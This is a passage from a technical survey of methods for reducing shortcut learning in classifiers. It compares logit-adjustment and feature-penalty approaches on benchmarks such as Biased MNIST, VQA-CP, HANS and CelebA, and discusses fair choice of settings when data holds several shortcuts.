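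On the digits, SoftCon scored 65.0%, 88.6%, 93.1% and 95.2% at the four correlations, from strongest to weakest. ReBias scored 26.5% at the strongest. Part of SoftCon's advantage may come from random changes that Hong and Yang made to the brightness, contrast and saturation of its training images. These changes disturb the colour cue directly, and the other methods were trained without them.

SoftCon also depends on the precision of the shortcut model. In an appendix, Hong and Yang replaced the one-pixel network with networks that could read shape. With the worst of these, accuracy at 0.995 fell from 93.1% to 68.9%, below that of plain training.

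In *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss*, Deng and Yang (2025) combine a term that groups images by class with one that keeps two altered copies of the same image close together. They report a 22.9% improvement over earlier contrastive losses on one-cue Biased MNIST. Because they compare their loss with other contrastive methods, the result does not show whether adjusting logits or penalising features works better.

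### Logits against features when colour labels exist

Hong and Yang's other experiment comes closer to answering that question, because every method in both approaches receives the colour of each training image. The logit method, which they call BiasBal, adds the log of each digit's frequency for the given colour. Liu and colleagues derived the same logit correction a year later.

The feature methods differ in what they penalise. EnD pushes apart the features of images with the same colour and aligns those of images with the same digit but different colours. BiasCon is the version of SoftCon for known colours, and pulls together only images of the same digit with different colours. FairKL, from Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compares two sets of distances. For a red 3, one set contains its distances to other red 3s and the other its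 distances to 3s of other colours. The penalty is

½ [ (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / σ₂² − log(σ₁²/σ₂²) − 1 ],

where μ₁ and σ₁² are the mean and variance of the first set and μ₂ and σ₂² those of the second. It is zero when both match. If the means are 0.2 and 0.8 and both variances are 0.04, the penalty is 4.5. If the means are equal but the variances are 0.01 and 0.04, it is still 0.32, whereas a penalty on the means alone would be zero. FairKL makes the same comparison for images of different digits.

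| Method | Acts on | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | – | 11.8 | 62.5 | 79.5 | 90.8 |
| Adversary of Kim and colleagues | features | 18.2 | 57.2 | 72.5 | 86.0 |
| EnD | features | 59.5 | 82.7 | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| Logit correction | logits | 76.8 | 91.2 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| FairKL with cross-entropy | features | 79.9 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 95.9 |
| FairKL with a contrastive loss | features | 90.5 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 97.9 |
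| BiasCon | features | 94.5 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.7 |

Logit correction beats the adversary by a wide margin. It also beats EnD at every correlation except 0.995, where the two tie. It is roughly level with FairKL when both use ordinary cross-entropy. The best feature methods also use a contrastive loss, which helps on its own. At a correlation of 0.999, Barbano and colleagues' contrastive loss scored 33.2% without any penalty.

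BiasCon's lead at 0.999 is uncertain, because it also benefits from altered colours and from sampling conflicting images more often. With both removed, Hong and Yang still measured 86.6%, but Barbano and colleagues measured 15.1%. The two groups' results are close at 0.995 and 0.990 and differ sharply only at 0.999, the most extreme setting. At that setting, a random batch of 128 images has about a 12% chance of containing any conflicting image, and without one BiasCon has no pairs to pull together.

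On photographs of faces, logit correction did better than BiasCon at recognising blond hair when gender was the cue (91.1% against 90.0%) and gender when age was the cue (78.8% against 75.7%), but BiasCon did better at recognising make-up (77.5% against 76.0%). In each of these tests, using both together gave the highest average over all combinations of label and cue.

Combining logit correction with ReBias worked less well than logit correction alone. Replacing the cross-entropy in ReBias with the corrected loss raised its accuracy on the digits from 26.5% to 45.5% at 0.999 and from 75.4% to 92.5% at 0.995, but logit correction alone reached 76.8% and 93.9%. Part of this difference may arise because Hong and Yang used the last epoch for the combination, but for logit correction alone kept the epoch that did best on a validation set with random colours. That choice changed accuracy by about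 five points for plain training at 0.995, which is too little to explain the 31-point gap at 0.999.

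## Comparisons on visual questions and sentence pairs

Most comparisons on language tasks use VQA-CP v2 for questions about pictures and HANS for pairs of sentences. In both tests, the shortcut comes from the way people wrote the training data, rather than from a colour that researchers added.

### Questions whose usual answers change

VQA-CP v2 (CP stands for "changing priors") is a rearranged version of VQA v2 in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Its makers sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped the examples that shared a type and an answer, and assigned whole groups to the training set or the test set. For questions starting with "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A model given only the question scores 16% on the test.

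The table gives accuracy on the shifted test. UpDn and SAN are two designs for the main model, and Pythia is another implementation of UpDn.

| Method | Main model | Plain training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary with entropy term (2018) | SAN | 24.96 | 33.29 |
| Adversary with entropy term (2018) | UpDn | 39.74 | 41.17 |
| Adversary with delayed start (2019) | Pythia | 38.80 | 42.33 |
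| Example weighting | UpDn | 39.18 | 40.06 |
| Product of experts | UpDn | 39.18 | 39.93 |
| Learned-Mixin | UpDn | 39.18 | 48.69 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | UpDn | 39.18 | 52.05 |
| RUBi | SAN | 24.96 | 37.63 |
| RUBi | UpDn | 39.74 | 44.23 |
| RUBi | its authors' own design | 38.46 | 47.11 |

RUBi's best-known score, 47.11, comes from Cadene and colleagues' own main model, so it is not directly comparable with the others. When both methods use the same main model, RUBi beats the adversary of Ramakrishnan and colleagues by 4.3 points with SAN and 3.1 points with UpDn. Clark and colleagues used the same public UpDn code as Ramakrishnan and colleagues. With that model, the plain product of experts gains less than a point, slightly less than the adversary. The two gated versions gain far more than either.

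The gate sets how much of the shortcut model's prediction to use on each example. This matters here because the question type predicts the answer much better for some questions than for others. For questions that start with "Is this a", the shortcut model's top answer is "no". Learned-Mixin set the gate to 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" but to 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" cannot be right. On the test data, the gate's rank correlation with the shortcut model's expected accuracy was 0.77.

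### Scoring well by reversing the frequencies

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that a method can do well on VQA-CP without making better use of the images. Answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the reverse of those in training because of how the test was built. If most training answers to a type of question are "yes", most test answers are "no".

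They built a guesser that ignores the picture. It counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in training, then picks answers at random, giving rarer ones a higher probability. If 90% of the training answers are "yes" and 10% are "no", the guesser answers "no" 90% of the time. When the test reverses the training frequencies, it is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. On the real yes/no questions it scored 83.25%, more than any published method they listed.

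| Method | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (UpDn) | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Adversary with entropy term | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 |
| Adversary with delayed start | 42.33 | 59.74 | 14.78 | 40.76 |
| RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |
| Random guesses, frequencies reversed | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
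| Plain training, top answer forbidden | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| Random-image penalty | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

The method in the second-to-last row forbids a plainly trained model from giving its top-ranked answer, which nearly doubles its accuracy on yes/no questions. The method in the last row adds copies of the training questions with random pictures and penalises the model for giving the original answer a high probability. This simple penalty has the highest overall score in the table.

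Most of the gains from the published methods are on yes/no questions too. RUBi raised the accuracy of its own main model from 42.85% to 68.65% on yes/no questions and from 12.81% to 20.28% on number questions, but left accuracy on the remaining questions almost unchanged (43.20% and 43.18%). With UpDn, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' adversary lowered accuracy on the remaining questions by 10.6 points. Grand and Belinkov found a stronger pattern of this kind on the first version of VQA-CP, where their adversary raised yes/no accuracy from 42.6% to 77.6% and lowered accuracy on the remaining questions from 42.7% to 27.0%.

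Learned-Mixin+H does better on the remaining questions, at 46.97%, which is three points above the plain UpDn model of Teney and colleagues but only one point above that of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Some of its yes/no gain may come from over-subtraction, the suspected cause of its errors on aligned digits, because predictions that go against the training frequencies score well on VQA-CP. When the model was trained and tested on VQA v2, the entropy penalty, which pushes the gate up, lowered yes/no accuracy from 81.2% to 65.1%. This fits the explanation but does not prove it.

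Two common practices hide the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers choose settings on the test set, which favours settings that reverse the frequencies. They also measure in-distribution accuracy after retraining on VQA v2, which pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers. This makes "yes" and "no" about equally common, so there is little to reverse. The random-image penalty scored only 2.7 points below plain training when retrained on VQA v2, but 10.5 points below it on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set.

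Cadene and colleagues offered evidence that RUBi makes models use the picture. Most bananas in the test set are green, and a model trained with RUBi gave answers about their colour that were closer to the test frequencies than a plainly trained model's were. However, reversing the training frequencies would have the same effect. Cadene and colleagues also compared the image regions the models attended to with those people looked at. With RUBi, the rank correlation rose by 0.012 for their own main model and 0.019 for SAN, and fell by 0.003 for UpDn, so there is little sign that RUBi improved the match.

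Questions that are neither yes/no nor number questions are a better test, because they have so many possible answers that reversed guessing scores almost zero. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested on these alone, a moderate random-image penalty raised accuracy on the shifted test set from 46.0% to 48.0% and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 59.1% to 56.9%. An earlier method, unshuffling, gained 4.7 points on the shifted set and lost 0.8 in distribution. Real improvement on VQA-CP is therefore possible, but it is much smaller than the gains in overall scores. Teney and colleagues recommend reporting these questions separately and testing the same trained model on questions held out from the training set.

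### Sentence pairs that share their words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, introduced HANS to test three rules of thumb that a model trained on MNLI might learn. Each leads it to predict entailment when it should not:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any sentence made from its words. "The actor was paid by the judge" would then entail "The actor paid the judge".
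- Subsequence: it entails any unbroken run of its words. "The judge near the actor slept" would entail "The actor slept".
- Constituent: it entails any complete phrase or clause within it. "If the actor slept, the judge left" would entail "The actor slept".

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. Half are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. Clark and colleagues tested BERT and an older recurrent network, both with the word-overlap shortcut model described earlier.

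| Training method | BERT, HANS | BERT, MNLI | Recurrent, HANS | Recurrent, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.40 | 84.24 | 50.58 | 78.73 |
| Example weighting | 69.19 | 83.54 | 52.85 | 77.03 |
| Product of experts | 67.92 | 82.97 | 53.69 | 76.63 |
| Learned-Mixin | 64.00 | 84.29 | 51.65 | 78.05 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 66.15 | 83.97 | 53.35 | 74.50 |

Example weighting beats every form of ensembling with BERT, but the product performs best with the recurrent network. Clark and colleagues noticed that BERT's results varied a lot between runs and suspected that the added complexity of ensembling made this worse. Weighting's 1.3-point lead over the product with BERT is therefore weak evidence that weighting is better.

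Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found the opposite order in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They trained BERT with the predictions of Clark and colleagues' own shortcut model and reported the median of three runs. On HANS, the product scored 71.0%, weighting 69.2% and plain training 63.8%. Both methods clearly beat plain training in both studies, but which of the two is better remains open.

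Liu and colleagues also tested whether the gains on HANS carried over to other tests. They used two shortcut models, one for word overlap and one that takes only the hypothesis as input and classifies 60.4% of MNLI pairs correctly.

| Test | Plain training | Overlap, weighting | Overlap, product | Hypothesis only, weighting | Hypothesis only, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 |
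| Pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 |
| Pairs that go against surface patterns in the hypothesis | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| Average of four general test sets | 58.0 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 |

Correcting for word overlap helped on HANS but slightly lowered accuracy on the hypothesis tests and the general test sets. The hypothesis-only product did not help even on the two tests designed for its cue, and weighting gained less than a point on them. A high score on HANS thus shows that a model relies less on word overlap, but it is little evidence about the model's other shortcuts.

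Liu and colleagues then added a third shortcut model, based on sentence length. When they added the log-probabilities of all three shortcut models to those of a single main model, it scored 61.5% on HANS, lower than with plain training. They also trained three main models separately, each with example weighting for one cue, and combined their predictions. This scored 72.5% but requires running all three main models.

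### Correcting attention as well as logits

In a transformer such as BERT, attention weights determine how much each word's features draw on those of every other word. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* that adjusting the logits gives the attention layers only a weak, indirect signal. Their method, READ, applies a product of experts to the predictions and also combines the attention weights of the two models.

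The shortcut model and the main model share most of their parameters, but each computes its own attention weights, a_b for the shortcut model and a_m for the main model. During training, the main prediction uses

a_e = (1 − α) a_m + α a_b, with α = 0.1.

After training, the classifier uses only the main model's attention weights, a_m. Suppose a combined weight of 0.30 on a word that appears in both sentences best fits the training data, and the shortcut model gives that word 0.60. The shortcut model contributes 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.06, so the main model's weight needs to be only (0.30 − 0.06) / 0.9, or about 0.27. The researchers also tried multiplying the attention weights, as the product does with probabilities, but training became unstable. When weights are multiplied, changing one from one hundred-millionth to one millionth changes the result a hundredfold.

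The table compares READ with earlier methods, all using BERT-base. Wang and colleagues took most of the earlier scores from the original papers, so differences of a point or two may come from different training setups.

| Method | Acts on | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | – | 60.2 | 84.8 |
| Product of experts, word overlap | logits | 67.9 | 83.0 |
| Product of experts, calibrated | logits | 70.7 | 84.1 |
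| DCT | features | 68.3 | 84.2 |
| Kernel-Whitening | features | 70.9 | – |
| READ | logits and attention | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| READ, shortcut model kept at test time | – | 64.8 | 83.6 |

DCT uses contrastive learning to reduce shortcut features, and Kernel-Whitening transforms the sentence features to remove their nonlinear correlations with the shortcut. Both score within the range of the logit methods, so these results don't clearly favour either family.

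READ has the highest score on HANS but loses 5.2 points on MNLI. On FEVER, the claim-checking task, it gains 11.0 points on the shifted test and loses 7.8 in-distribution. The best earlier method in the comparison, End2End, scored 71.2% on HANS and 83.2% on MNLI, so READ is 1.9 points higher on HANS and 3.6 points lower on MNLI. End2End also weights examples and adds noise to the features, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from attention.

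READ did change the attention weights as intended. Wang and colleagues measured them on PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. On average, plain BERT gave a word found in only one question 0.25 percentage points less attention than a shared word, while READ gave it 0.27 points more.

Adversarial training also acts inside the network, and researchers have used it mainly against hypothesis-only cues. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) focuses on SNLI because earlier researchers had found the strongest hypothesis-only cue there. On SICK, another dataset of sentence pairs, models that read only the hypothesis did not do significantly better than always choosing the most common label, so there may be little of this cue to correct. Belinkov and colleagues found that their encoder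 still contained much of the cue after adversarial training, and they conclude only that such techniques "may help" models rely on it less.

### Masking the most influential words

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, neither adjust the logits nor penalise hidden features. They penalise the main model if its prediction changes when the method hides the words that most influenced an ordinary classifier. The method has four steps:

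1. Train BERT in the ordinary way and find the three words in each training example that contribute most to its score for the true label.
2. Train a small shortcut model to predict the label from BERT's encodings of those three words.
3. Mask the three words at random, with a higher probability the more confident the shortcut model is.
4. Train the main model with cross-entropy plus λ times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its predictions for the original and the masked text.

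For two predictions p and q with average m, the divergence is

½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without masking is zero if masking changes nothing. If masking changes the prediction from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the divergence is about 0.15. With λ = 1.5, the value used for MNLI, this adds 0.22 to the loss.

DBR raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6% and left accuracy on MNLI unchanged at 84.5%. The gain on HANS was smaller than READ's, but DBR avoided READ's loss of in-distribution accuracy. Li and colleagues write that DBR beats every other method in their comparison on HANS, but their table lists one at 68.7%, and the comparison leaves out READ and the calibrated product. On PAWS, DBR reached 41.8%, compared with 57.4% for example weighting, although weighting lost almost six points of in-distribution accuracy.

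The main risk of masking influential words is that the classifier often needs them for the task. In "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", hiding "excellent" removes the evidence for the right answer. Masking at random is meant to limit this damage, and always masking the three words did give a lower score on HANS, 67.4%.

The shortcut model does not reliably identify the examples where masking is safe. It predicted the correct MNLI label for 97% of the examples on which Li and colleagues tested it, while Liu and colleagues' model reached 60% using the whole hypothesis. The three words probably provide more information than a shortcut would, because the method uses the true label to select them and BERT's encoding of each word also reflects the surrounding text. The shortcut model may therefore be highly confident only because BERT's encodings already contain the answer.

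### A small cost in accuracy on SNLI

Mathew reports that a "product of experts" hardly reduces accuracy on SNLI, from 89.30% with plain training to 89.10%. As explained earlier, the formula is a form of example weighting. The main model's predictions matched those of a hypothesis-only model on 49.85% of examples after plain training and 45.00% after weighting, which Mathew interprets as less reliance on the shortcut.

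Agreement is difficult to interpret without knowing how often the hypothesis-only model is right, because a perfect classifier would agree with it exactly that often. Mathew gives its accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. If 45.8% is correct, the weighted model's agreement is close to that of a perfect classifier, and the drop in agreement is probably an improvement. If 57.7% is correct, both main models agree with it less often than a perfect classifier would, and the drop could mean that weighting made the model avoid some right answers.

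The evidence for the choice of settings and for better generalisation is also thin. The chart that compares weighting strengths shows simulated results, not results from trained models. On 150 test pairs with negation and many shared words, the weighted model scored 82.7% and the plain one 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs.

### Tests on larger models

None of these experiments tests a remedy on a current large language model. Mathew's main model, ELECTRA-small, has 14 million parameters, and the HANS results for READ, DBR and the product of experts come from BERT-base, which has 110 million. Wang and colleagues leave generative models such as GPT-3 to future work, and Li and colleagues do the same for Llama 2 and Mistral, which are no longer current.

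Changing the model can matter more than changing the training method. In Liu and colleagues' tests with plain training, BERT-base scored 63.8% on HANS, RoBERTa-base 72.0% and RoBERTa-large 80.0%. RoBERTa-large also scored 89.9% on MNLI, compared with 83.5% for BERT-base. None of the remedies in the READ comparison improved both scores. Liu and colleagues tried the remedies only on BERT-base, so their results do not show whether ensembling or weighting would still help a model that already does this well.

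## Choosing settings fairly and facing several shortcuts at once

Every remedy has settings, such as the learning rate, the number of epochs or the weight of a penalty. Researchers usually train with several candidates and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is data held out of training. If this set has the same shortcut as the training data, this method favours networks that use the shortcut. Suppose 98% of the validation examples are aligned. A network that uses only the cue misclassifies every conflicting example but still scores 98%, so researchers would choose it over a network that ignores the cue and scores 90%.

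Choosing settings on the shifted test set avoids this, but it assumes that the user knows how the data will shift. Clark and colleagues chose the weight of Learned-Mixin+H's entropy penalty this way, which they call "an important caveat". The weight was 0.03 for HANS and 2.0 for SQuAD, so a user could not safely reuse one from another task. On SQuAD, the gate gave no gain without the penalty, so the whole improvement depends on a setting chosen on the test data. The plain product of experts has no such weight, so its scores are a fairer estimate of what a user would get.

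Clark and colleagues suggest choosing settings on data with a related but not identical shift. None of their datasets came with such a set.

### Selecting a model without cue labels

*Change is Hard* (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and compared rules for choosing among them when the validation data has no cue labels. The table shows how much worst-group accuracy each rule loses compared with always choosing the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays.

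| The rule chooses the model with the highest | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −15.0 |
| average of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| accuracy on its worst class | −5.0 | −0.4 | −1.8 |

Worst-class accuracy needs only class labels, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses it for data without cue labels. It works if the shortcut harms one class more than the others. On CelebA, for example, the rarest group is blond men, who belong to the rarer class. Worst-class accuracy would not help with one-cue Biased MNIST, where a network that uses only colour gets about 99.7% of every class right.

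Overall accuracy can be enough for choosing settings if the validation set is free of the shortcut. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports good worst-group results on Waterbirds when settings are chosen this way, and attributes them to the fairly balanced validation set. GERNE's results on Waterbirds and CelebA, described earlier, fit this explanation.

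Many methods that train without cue labels still depend on them for choosing settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. This treats the methods equally, but it overstates what any of them would achieve for a user who has no cue labels.

### Too few conflicting examples

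Cue labels help little if the validation set has hardly any conflicting examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) deliberately created this situation, with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In half of its artificial datasets, 98% of each class was aligned, which left two validation images in each of the two conflicting groups. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image in it changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. On microscope images in which a hospital's colour tint predicted cancer, a plainly trained network had an average group accuracy of 75.0% on the validation set and 55.3% on the test set.

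RR-ClArC, one of the methods tested, is a representation penalty. It finds the direction in feature space that encodes the cue and penalises the squared change in the network's output along that direction. On synthetic images of squares, it scored 79.6% with the true cue labels and 86.8% with inferred labels that were almost all correct. Slightly worse labels should not improve a method by seven points, so the difference probably comes from noise, including noise in choosing the settings.

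Searching more settings increases the risk of selecting a poor network that scored well by luck. A network that gets 30% of conflicting examples right has a 0.8% chance of getting all four validation examples right. Among 100 such networks, the chance that at least one does so would be 56% if their results were independent. A network that gets 80% right would miss at least one of the four 59% of the time, and the weaker network could then be selected instead.

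*ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies learning across many groups, reports a similar problem. With 26,000 training points, choosing settings by the loss on the worst group improved that group's results. With 260, this method was unreliable and sometimes gave that group worse results than choosing by overall loss. The paper therefore recommends overall loss for small samples. That advice doesn't suit validation data with a strong shortcut, because overall loss then rewards using the shortcut. Average group accuracy is a reasonable compromise, since it gives conflicting examples full weight and is less noisy than worst-group accuracy. With two examples per group, however, even the average is too noisy, and the user needs to collect more.

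### Seven methods under one protocol

Shrestha and colleagues compared seven methods against plain training, using the same network for every method on a given dataset. For each method, they searched three learning rates and four weight decays, then the method's own settings, and chose the values that gave the best average group accuracy on validation data. The comparison therefore shows what the methods can do when the user knows the shift.

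Four of the methods have appeared earlier: GroupDRO, RUBi, Learning Not to Learn (the adversary of Kim and colleagues) and Learning from Failure. The other three are:

- Group upweighting divides each example's loss by the number of training examples in its group.
- IRMv1, a form of invariant risk minimisation, looks for features that allow one classifier to be optimal in every group. It penalises the gradient of each group's loss with respect to a common scaling of the logits.
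- Spectral decoupling, from *Gradient Starvation*, adds (λ/2)‖ŷ − γ‖² to the loss, where ŷ are the logits. This stops the logits from growing large on one easy feature, so the network still has a reason to learn others.

Spectral decoupling and Learning from Failure need no cue labels. RUBi's shortcut branch received the cue labels directly, so it could not learn the task from the image. The study does not include logit ensembling or ReBias. Its evidence on the two families comes mainly from RUBi, which scales logits, and Learning Not to Learn, which changes features.

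The comparison used three datasets, including CelebA and seven-cue Biased MNIST. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue. Seven-cue Biased MNIST places a digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. The cues are the background's colour, the digit's colour and position, the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells, and the pattern and colour of a texture. Each cue independently takes the value usually paired with the digit in 70% of training images, but all seven are random in the test images. Each cue predicts the digit much less reliably than colour does in one-cue Biased MNIST, but a vote among all seven would correctly identify about 98% of the training digits.

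GQA-OOD contains questions about pictures. It splits each narrow kind of question, such as those about the colour of bags, into questions with common answers and questions with rare ones. The score is the average of the accuracies on the two sets.

| Method | CelebA | Seven-cue Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group upweighting | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
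| GroupDRO | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRMv1 | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

No method scores best on every dataset. Learning from Failure leads by more than 14 points on the digits, but on CelebA it does worse than plain training. The digit scores are averages of three runs, but the other two columns come from single runs, so differences of one or two points there mean little. The searches for settings also differed in size. RUBi had no settings of its own to tune, while spectral decoupling had two, with six candidate values each on the digits and GQA-OOD.

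The gains on CelebA came with lower accuracy on the larger groups. GroupDRO raised accuracy on blond men from 42.8% to 80.0%, but lowered it from 99.3% to 91.2% on other men and from 95.9% to 90.9% on women who are not blond. RUBi reached 68.9% on blond men and lost less than three points on each of those larger groups.

The GQA-OOD column hides large differences, because the methods with cue labels need someone to decide what the cue is. Shrestha and colleagues tried four definitions and averaged the results:

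| Cue definition | Number of groups | Group upweighting | GroupDRO | RUBi | Learning Not to Learn | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common or rare answer | 2 | 43.3 | 46.9 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 47.2 |
| Type of answer | 115 | 26.4 | 10.8 | 5.6 | 32.4 | 40.4 |
| The answer itself | 1,833 | 26.0 | 28.6 | – | – | 35.8 |
| Narrow kind of question | 133,328 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 22.6 | 10.7 | 33.8 |

With two groups, every method is within 2.4 points of plain training, so the 16-point deficit of Learning Not to Learn comes almost entirely from the definitions with many groups. The study used only 10% of the training data to choose settings for GQA-OOD, which may have added to the failures.

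### Shortcuts that nobody labelled

RUBi's 38.9% on the digits is also an average, over seven experiments that each labelled a different cue. Its accuracy ranged from 24.0% with digit colour labelled to 49.5% with the colour of the distracting objects labelled. It beat plain training in four of the seven experiments.

Shrestha and colleagues tested which cues a network used by comparing its accuracy on images where a given cue was aligned and on images where it was conflicting. A gap near zero means that the network hardly relies on that cue. When digit colour was labelled, RUBi largely removed the network's reliance on that cue but not on the others. Its gap for digit colour was 4.3 points, compared with 35.9 for plain training, but its gap for background colour was 33.9 points, slightly more than the 31.2 for plain training.

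With Learning Not to Learn, by contrast, the gap for digit colour was 18.9 points when digit colour was labelled and 16.7 when background colour was labelled, so labelling the cue made no clear difference. Its gaps were smaller than those of plain training, but its average accuracy was no higher.

Labelling more cues did not solve the problem. Shrestha and colleagues started with the cue that plain training exploited most by their ranking and added the others one at a time:

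| Labelled cues | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | 21.5 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 43.2 | 44.0 |
| GroupDRO | 25.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 | 19.9 | 21.9 | 19.7 | 16.6 |
| RUBi | 34.5 | 27.9 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 44.1 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| IRMv1 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 24.9 | 25.6 | 28.4 | 24.8 | 21.8 |

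Plain training scores 42.0% and guessing scores 10%. Shrestha and colleagues write that every method with cue labels scores below plain training, but their appendix has three exceptions, each of which beats it by about two points or less.

With five of the seven cues labelled, RUBi classified 88.2% of images correctly when the colour of the distracting objects was aligned and 1.2% when it was conflicting. The network relied almost entirely on this colour, which was one of the two unlabelled cues and evidently easier to learn than the digit. With all seven cues labelled, RUBi learned nothing useful, probably because the shortcut branch could then predict nearly every training digit, which left little for the main model to learn.

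Group upweighting's recovery is less encouraging, because it probably comes from the method becoming more like plain training. Seven cues with ten values each allow ten million combinations for every digit, so most images that conflict on two or more cues are alone or nearly alone in their group. These images therefore all get about the same weight.

Shrestha and colleagues chose the digit settings in single runs with one cue labelled, so poor tuning may explain part of the collapse with more cues. The collapse is still a warning for users, who would have to tune the settings again with every cue they add.

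The choice of network also affects which cues become shortcuts. The original network made little use of the digit's position, with gaps of 2.2 to 8.7 points across methods. Adding layers that give the network access to coordinates raised the gaps to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four ways of reducing one kind of social bias in ten language models, and found that they often made the model more biased in other respects. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) uses UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and a second object. FairerCLIP scores 81.3% overall and 58.1% on its worst combination of the two shortcuts. A competing method, SEM, scores 78.6% overall but 61.3% on its worst combination. Choosing by overall accuracy would therefore favour FairerCLIP, although it copes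 less well with the two shortcuts together.

### How much the tuning data matters

Shrestha and colleagues also varied the data on which they chose the settings. If a group makes up a share p_g of the training data and the model's accuracy on it is Acc_g, they choose by

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α Acc_g / Σ p_g^α.

At α = 1 this is ordinary in-distribution accuracy, and at α = 0 every group counts equally. Negative values give rare groups more weight than common ones, and values above 1 exaggerate the training imbalance. Suppose 95% of examples are aligned. Network A gets 99% of the aligned examples and 40% of the conflicting ones right, while network B gets 90% and 85% right.

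| α | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 89.8 |
| 0.5 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| 0 | 69.5 | 87.5 |
| −1 | 43.0 | 85.3 |

The choice changes from A to B between α = 1 and α = 0.5, so a validation set only somewhat more balanced than the training data can be enough.

For each method, they trained nine models and chose among them at seven values of α from −1 to 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most for group upweighting, GroupDRO and RUBi, the three methods with cue labels that had improved on plain training. It varied least for Learning Not to Learn and IRMv1, but neither had improved on plain training. Learning from Failure was sensitive to q, the exponent in its generalised cross-entropy. The usual value of 0.7 gave 86% on blond men but low accuracy on everyone else, and the best value was 0.1.

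Shrestha and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on methods that don't use cue labels. Their digit results support this, but later results are less favourable. In *Change is Hard*, with no cue labels for training or validation, Learning from Failure averaged 52.9% on the worst group across the 12 datasets, compared with 59.9% for plain training.

### Whether a ranking carries over

Even a fair comparison on one dataset may be a poor guide to results on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results for 22 methods on eight benchmarks. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on group-balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied contexts.

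They argue that a useful benchmark must make plain training fail on some groups, must separate the methods, and must rank them much as similar benchmarks do. To measure similarity, they train one model plainly and another with group weights, and calculate

K = log [P(worst group's labels | weighted model) / P(worst group's labels | plain model)].

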